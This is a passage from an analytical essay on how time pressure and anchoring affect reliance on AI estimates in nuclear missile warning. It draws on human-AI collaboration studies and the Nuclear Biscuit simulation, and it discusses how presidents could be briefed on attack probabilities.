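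Relying more on the AI under time pressure isn't necessarily a mistake. If two estimates have unrelated errors, the best weight for the machine is h² / (h² + a²), where h is the person's typical error and a is the machine's. The countdown increased the experts' unaided error by 13 percent. If 0.48 was the right weight without a countdown, the right weight with one would be 0.54, which is the weight the experts gave. The exact match is partly luck, because the experts and the AI probably made larger errors on some of the same images, and the formula assumes their errors are unrelated. Even so, the experts' heavier reliance on the AI is not clear evidence of bias.

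Part of the increase may not reflect the AI's influence. Hurried estimates vary more from one occasion to the next, and this formula counts any random change between the two rounds as weight given to the AI.

Relying more on software under time pressure is harder to defend in missile warning than in pathology. The pathology AI's estimate was as good at ten seconds as it would have been after an hour, so the time limit worsened only the human's judgment. Early in a missile warning, the software has data from fewer sensors, so a short deadline weakens its estimate as well as the officer's. An officer who relies more on the software because time is short could be doing so when it is least reliable.

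Other studies have found opposite effects. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study in which they depended on it less.

### Whether the person or the AI answers first

Some of the disagreement may come from when people see the AI's prediction. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), people saw an AI's prediction about a student's performance from the start and were given different amounts of time to respond. With more time, they were less likely to stick to the AI's answer. The paper attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number available and adjust too little. Adjusting takes effort, and people stop once they reach a plausible answer, so someone in a hurry stops sooner.

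Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision. This seems to conflict with Rastogi's finding that extra time helped people move away from the AI's answer. But Cao's participants had already given their own answer and generally kept to it, so extra time may have helped them move away from that first answer instead. The time they had to first look at the problem also mattered, but its effect depended on the task.

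If a deadline favors whatever came first, it seems sensible to have officers judge the evidence before they see the machine's figure, but this takes longer and may not fully prevent overreliance. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles and showed the AI's recommendation either with the puzzle or after they had answered. Under time pressure, people who saw it with the puzzle were significantly faster and about as accurate. Overreliance also rose marginally among people who answered first.

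NORAD's commander may have about 30 seconds for an assessment, which is too little time to make one judgment without the software and then another with it. A warning center could avoid the delay by having two people work in parallel. One would assess the sensor data without the software's figure while the other used it, and the commander would hear both assessments.

Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a modified form of Bayes' rule:

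odds after = (likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence)^α × (likelihood ratio of the AI's answer)^β × (odds before)^γ

A perfect reasoner would have α, β and γ all equal to 1. Someone who anchors on the AI has a β above 1. In the earlier peacetime example, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9,900 raised a one-in-a-million chance of attack to 1 percent. A hurried officer with no other evidence and a β of 1.5 would treat that ratio as 9,900^1.5, or about 985,000, and put the chance of attack at about 50 percent. The 1.5 is invented, and nobody has measured β for warning officers. But because β is an exponent, a modest bias distorts the estimate most when the signal is strong and the event is rare.

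### A time limit combined with a confidence label

Testing whether a deadline changes how people read uncertainty requires varying the time limit and the display separately. No experiment appears to have done this fully. The closest is the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which had 479 participants.

Participants had either 10 or 25 seconds for each case. Under the policy the researchers favored, they had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, so that they spent more time where the AI was most likely to be wrong. One group under this policy also saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high", and they were better at rejecting the AI's answer when it was unsure and wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same under every policy, so this improvement must have been small or offset by losses elsewhere.

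Because the "low" label always came with the longer time, the experiment can't show whether people would have used the label with only 10 seconds. A president would face that situation, because a missile's flight time is no longer when the software's confidence is low.

The policy could still help a warning center that has several alarms to check and too few analysts. But it would work poorly for the most dangerous kind of error, a confident false alarm, because analysts would spend the least time checking it.

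### The Nuclear Biscuit

The main evidence on the pressure of a nuclear decision itself comes from the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute, created the simulation. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

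In *15 minutes to save the world*, Borger (2021) describes trying a simulated nuclear attack as a reporter for The Guardian. A siren went off in the Oval Office, and a military aide took him down to a bunker, where a voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. Officials thought "with high confidence" that the missiles were heading for the US mainland, most likely for the missile silos. While he listened, a Secret Service officer told him about the evacuation helicopters. It took him a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn off the siren, and by then he wasn't sure what he had missed.

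A general told him that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if he did not decide before a clock reached zero. The aide laid out three options, which would kill between 5 million and 45 million Russians. If a participant hesitates, the voice grows more insistent: "Mr. President, I need your guidance!" (D'Agostino (2022), in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, quotes the line.)

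In Borger's account, "high confidence" applied to where the missiles were going, not to whether they existed. When he asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, his aides said it was impossible to know for sure. His national security adviser then recalled that the daily briefing had mentioned an attempted attack on the early warning network. He heard the most important doubt about the warning only because he asked. He rejected all three options and ordered that a strike wait until the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real.

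Most participants chose differently. *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's summary of a podcast interview with Weiner, reports that two-thirds launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond". The two descriptions don't quite agree, perhaps because some people, like Borger, postponed the strike or improvised another response. Neither source gives the number of participants or separates the students from the professionals.

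Weiner said that participants felt the uncertainty and wished they knew more, but decided anyway because of the pressure. She thinks some picked an option just to end the experience. If so, they understood that the warning was doubtful, but the deadline stopped them from acting on that doubt. Clearer wording alone would not fix this.

These accounts do not report how many participants asked what "high confidence" meant or whether the sensors could be wrong. The transcripts should allow a count. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited records of what participants did in the simulation and said in interviews afterwards, with release set for 1 December 2025.

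Time pressure alone also can't explain the two-thirds figure. All three options involved a strike, which may have mattered as much as the deadline. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which more people declined to launch when "don't launch" was a listed option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Those who switched had mostly been choosing the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner takes this to mean they had wanted a fourth option but hadn't thought to ask for it.

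If every option on the card assumes that the attack is real, a president told that there is a 30 percent chance it isn't has no option that takes that chance into account. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. A president who had just heard that radar would report in four minutes could then see an option to wait for that report.

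Extra time does not guarantee better thinking. Borger still had a few minutes left when he ran out of ideas and froze.

### When the first estimate changes

A warning can change completely within minutes. In the earlier satellite-only example, the chance of attack was 30 percent, and radar would soon move it to 90 percent or 2 percent. Suppose a president anchors on the first figure and moves only three-quarters of the way to the new one:

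| Radar result | Correct probability | What the president believes |
|---|---|---|
| Supports an attack | 90% | 75% |
| Points to a false alarm | 2% | 9% |

The same habit makes the president too calm during a real attack and too worried during a false alarm. A president who still put the chance of an attack at 9 percent might keep bombers in the air, and other countries' forces tense, after the evidence no longer justified it.

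The three-quarters figure is only an illustration. In the experiments on students' grades and tumor cells, the AI never revised its answers, so the results support the general idea that people stay too close to a first number, but not a particular estimate of how close. People might also adjust more readily when the source withdraws its earlier figure than when they have to disagree with it on their own.

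Giving the president an early estimate from people who have seen the data seems better than withholding it. If officers said nothing until the radar data arrived, they would prevent anchoring, but the president would lose minutes in which to take easy precautions, and a submarine missile might leave no time for a second report. If they reported a possible launch without a number, the president would probably guess one, and that guess would become the anchor.

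Announcing the revision in advance would help: "The estimate is 30 percent. Radar will report in four minutes and will probably move it close to 90 or close to 2." The president would then know that the first figure was temporary and that a large change would not mean someone had made a mistake. However, a frightened listener might remember only the 90.

When the update comes, the officer should give the new probability and say that it replaces the old one. "The chance of attack is now 2 percent. Radar shows no missiles" is safer than "The chance has dropped by 28 points", which makes the president recall the old figure and subtract. Saying that the new estimate replaces the old one also matters when the danger has risen, because the 90 percent already includes the satellite data.

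Updates can come too often. The software the Pentagon wants would produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and a president who heard estimates of 30, 34, 31 and 38 percent within a minute would have trouble following anything else on the call. Officers could limit their interruptions to times when a new kind of sensor had reported or the estimate had crossed the threshold for some action. Someone would have to set those thresholds beforehand, and the officers would also need to mention a steady rise that had not yet crossed one.

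In Brzezinski's account of his night-time calls, the first two gave him only a number of missiles, 250 and then 2,200. If it happened that way, the update made a false warning more convincing. If he had heard in the first call that other sensors had not yet confirmed the launch, he would have known what to ask in the second.

### One short phrase or a fuller message

The case for a single graded statement, such as "high confidence", is that a president may not take in anything longer. Borger missed details even in a simulation. In The New World's *The brain and the bomb*, the neuroscientist Moran Cerf says the book of strike options is so thick that a president could hardly read it in the time available. Weiner told Scientific American that in a crisis people forget what they had told themselves they would remember.

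These are good reasons to keep a message short, but not to cut it to two words. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a 30-second briefing can contain roughly 75 words. The earlier message for a single peacetime alarm, which gave a percentage, a frequency and the normal risk, has fewer than 30 words and takes about 11 seconds to say. It is harder to absorb while an alarm sounds and other people talk, but turning off the siren would probably help more than removing a sentence.

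A short phrase can also cause delay. If a president has to ask what "high confidence" refers to, as Borger in effect did, the question and answer may take longer than a fuller message would have. A president who doesn't ask may misread the warning.

The best evidence that officials can use a fuller message comes from Friedman and Zeckhauser's test of the three kinds of confidence, but those officials read at their own pace. The officers who became more willing to wait when they saw numbers also had no time limit. Nobody knows whether either group would respond the same way under a deadline, which is why advocates of a fuller message usually recommend practice along with it.

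Some indirect evidence suggests that practice would help. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15) was associated with a weight on the AI that was 0.06 lower, a difference as large as the effect of the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues also cite Rastogi's finding that people who knew more about the task moved away from the AI's predictions more effectively. But only two of the pathologists had less than five years' experience, and their practice was in judging tissue. A president who rehearsed would be learning to interpret a message, which is a different and perhaps easier skill.

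Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills. Others occasionally joined table-top exercises, but more often sent someone in their place. A fuller message that depends on training is therefore risky, because the president in office may not have trained. Training the advisers is more realistic, though in past exercises and incidents they have often missed the call.

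If the alarm in every drill turns out to be a real attack, the president will learn to assume that alarms are real. In the peacetime example, only one alarm in 101 would be real, and no president will do 101 drills to experience that ratio. Trainers could make most drills false alarms and tell the president how much rarer real attacks are than they are in the drills.

Drills also need to cover different kinds of uncertainty. In an interview with CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, Gallagher compares the game *Nuclear Decisions* with the film *A House of Dynamite*. In the film, the missile soon proves real, and the uncertainty is about who launched it and why. A president who had practised only with false alarms might hear "the launch is confirmed" and think every question had been answered. At the end of each drill, trainers could ask the president what the probability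 of attack was, what it referred to and what would have changed it. The answers would measure understanding more directly than counting launches does.

Researchers could use a simulator like the Nuclear Biscuit to compare the two kinds of message. They could show some participants "high confidence" and others a probability with the time of the next report, and give half of each group less time to decide. They would need about 130 people in each of the four resulting groups, or more than 500 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share who launch from two-thirds to one-half. Testing whether time pressure changed the effect of the message would require more people. Recruiting that many officials for a virtual reality study would be hard, but a version without virtual reality could run online or in a war college classroom.
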